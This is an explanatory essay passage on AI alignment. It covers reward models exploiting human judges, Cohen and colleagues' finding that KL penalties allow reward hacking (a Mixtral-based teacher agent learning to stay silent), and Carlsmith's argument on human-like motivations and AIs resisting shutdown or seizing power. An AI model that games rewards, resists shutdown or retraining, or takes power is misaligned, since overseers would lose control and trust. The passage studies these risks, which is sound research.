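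The argument that a human-like system is safe also doesn't apply to a capable system that developers train further to pass as human. Such training rewards the model when a judge takes it for a human, and the model can learn to exploit the judge. The system may also have abilities that no human has, and a convincing conversation gives little information about how it would use them. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in a Turing test is therefore no evidence that the model is safe.

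Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from the original predictor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this protects less than it seems to, because a model can stay fairly close to a good imitation of a person and still do something that person never would. Suppose a person would never do a certain harmful thing, but the predictor can't be sure of this and gives it a 1% chance. The predictor is still a very good imitation, with a KL divergence from person to predictor of only 0.01. A model that does the harmful thing every time has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from the predictor, but an infinite divergence from the person.

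The problem is worst in new situations. When something happens for the first time, an ideal predictor must remain uncertain about how people will respond, and it gives some probability to any behaviour with a simple description. Reinforcement learning can then select whichever of these behaviours earns the most reward. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the divergence this requires, which depends on how simply the reward and the new event can be described. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

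Limiting the total variation distance from the starting model would be worse than limiting the KL divergence. Even if the starting model imitates humans perfectly, a model allowed to differ from it by 0.01 earns the most reward by shifting 0.01 of its probability to the highest-reward actions. A limit on the KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the starting model gives zero probability.

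Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with Mixtral, a language model trained only on prediction. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral as the student, and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. They also capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation. With a cap of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either. Each silent reply received a neutral score of 0.5, and silence left room for many such scores in one conversation.

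With a limit of 10, the agent still used most of the permitted divergence to switch to empty replies, with moderate success. A divergence of 10 is roughly enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in reply to remarks like the student's. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral's better about 85% of the time. A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues say the systems they used were too weak to show the full problem. But the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can turn a decent imitator of people into something quite unlike them while the measured divergence stays small.

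The proposed remedy is a more cautious predictor. It uses several plausible models of the human demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The remaining probability goes to asking a human for help. If the true model is among them, the predictor never gives an action a higher probability than the human does, so a requirement to stay close to the predictor is at least as strict as a requirement to stay close to the human. Nobody had a practical version when the paper was written, because the exact calculation is infeasible.

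### Does a safe system have to be human-like?

A machine might also be safe without closely resembling people. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) defends this view against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to give AI a tangle of strange drives. They argue that a superintelligent AI with such drives would take over the world and turn it into something people would find worthless.

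Carlsmith uses "human-like" for motivations built from human concepts, whether or not any human has them. An AI that wants only to make paperclips is human-like in this sense if it means the same thing by "paperclip" as people do, so human-likeness doesn't guarantee safety. He also argues that safety doesn't require human-likeness, because an AI needs to reject options such as seizing power or resisting shutdown in the dangerous situations it actually meets, and it can do this for reasons that people would find odd.

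Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The second AI may still be honest whenever it matters, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty usually agree in practice. Similarly, an image classifier can recognise cats reliably even though it misclassifies some altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person. Small differences matter much more when a system pushes a concept to its extreme, for example by trying to create the most cat-like image possible. He therefore wants AI to treat honesty as a rule about which actions to reject, rather than reshape the world in pursuit of a goal.

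Most developers want a system that doesn't resist being switched off or retrained, and close imitation of humans could make this harder to achieve. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed. A faithful imitation of a person might resist shutdown or retraining for the same reasons.

Carlsmith accepts that strange motivations make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He also takes seriously the worry that an AI with a long-term goal will find a harmful course of action that its rules don't forbid. One commenter on his essay doubts that current training would make such rules a deep part of an AI's motivation, and expects an AI that plans well to get around them. Carlsmith calls it "extremely dangerous" to trust that a smarter-than-human AI with strange drives will refuse power. He hopes that less powerful systems, which people can test and restrict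 more easily, will help researchers find a better approach first.

Some proposals keep human-likeness as a goal but apply it more narrowly. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) describes the Moral Turing Test, which asks for likeness only in moral behaviour. A machine could pass this test and still be easy to recognise as a machine from its typing or arithmetic. However, like any other behavioural test, it would give only limited evidence of how the machine would behave in untested situations.

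*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposes making AI resemble people internally, by giving it something like their innate social and moral drives. It argues that if people are capable of bringing about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AI probably is too. This approach would address the causes of the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, but nobody yet knows how to write such drives into a program.
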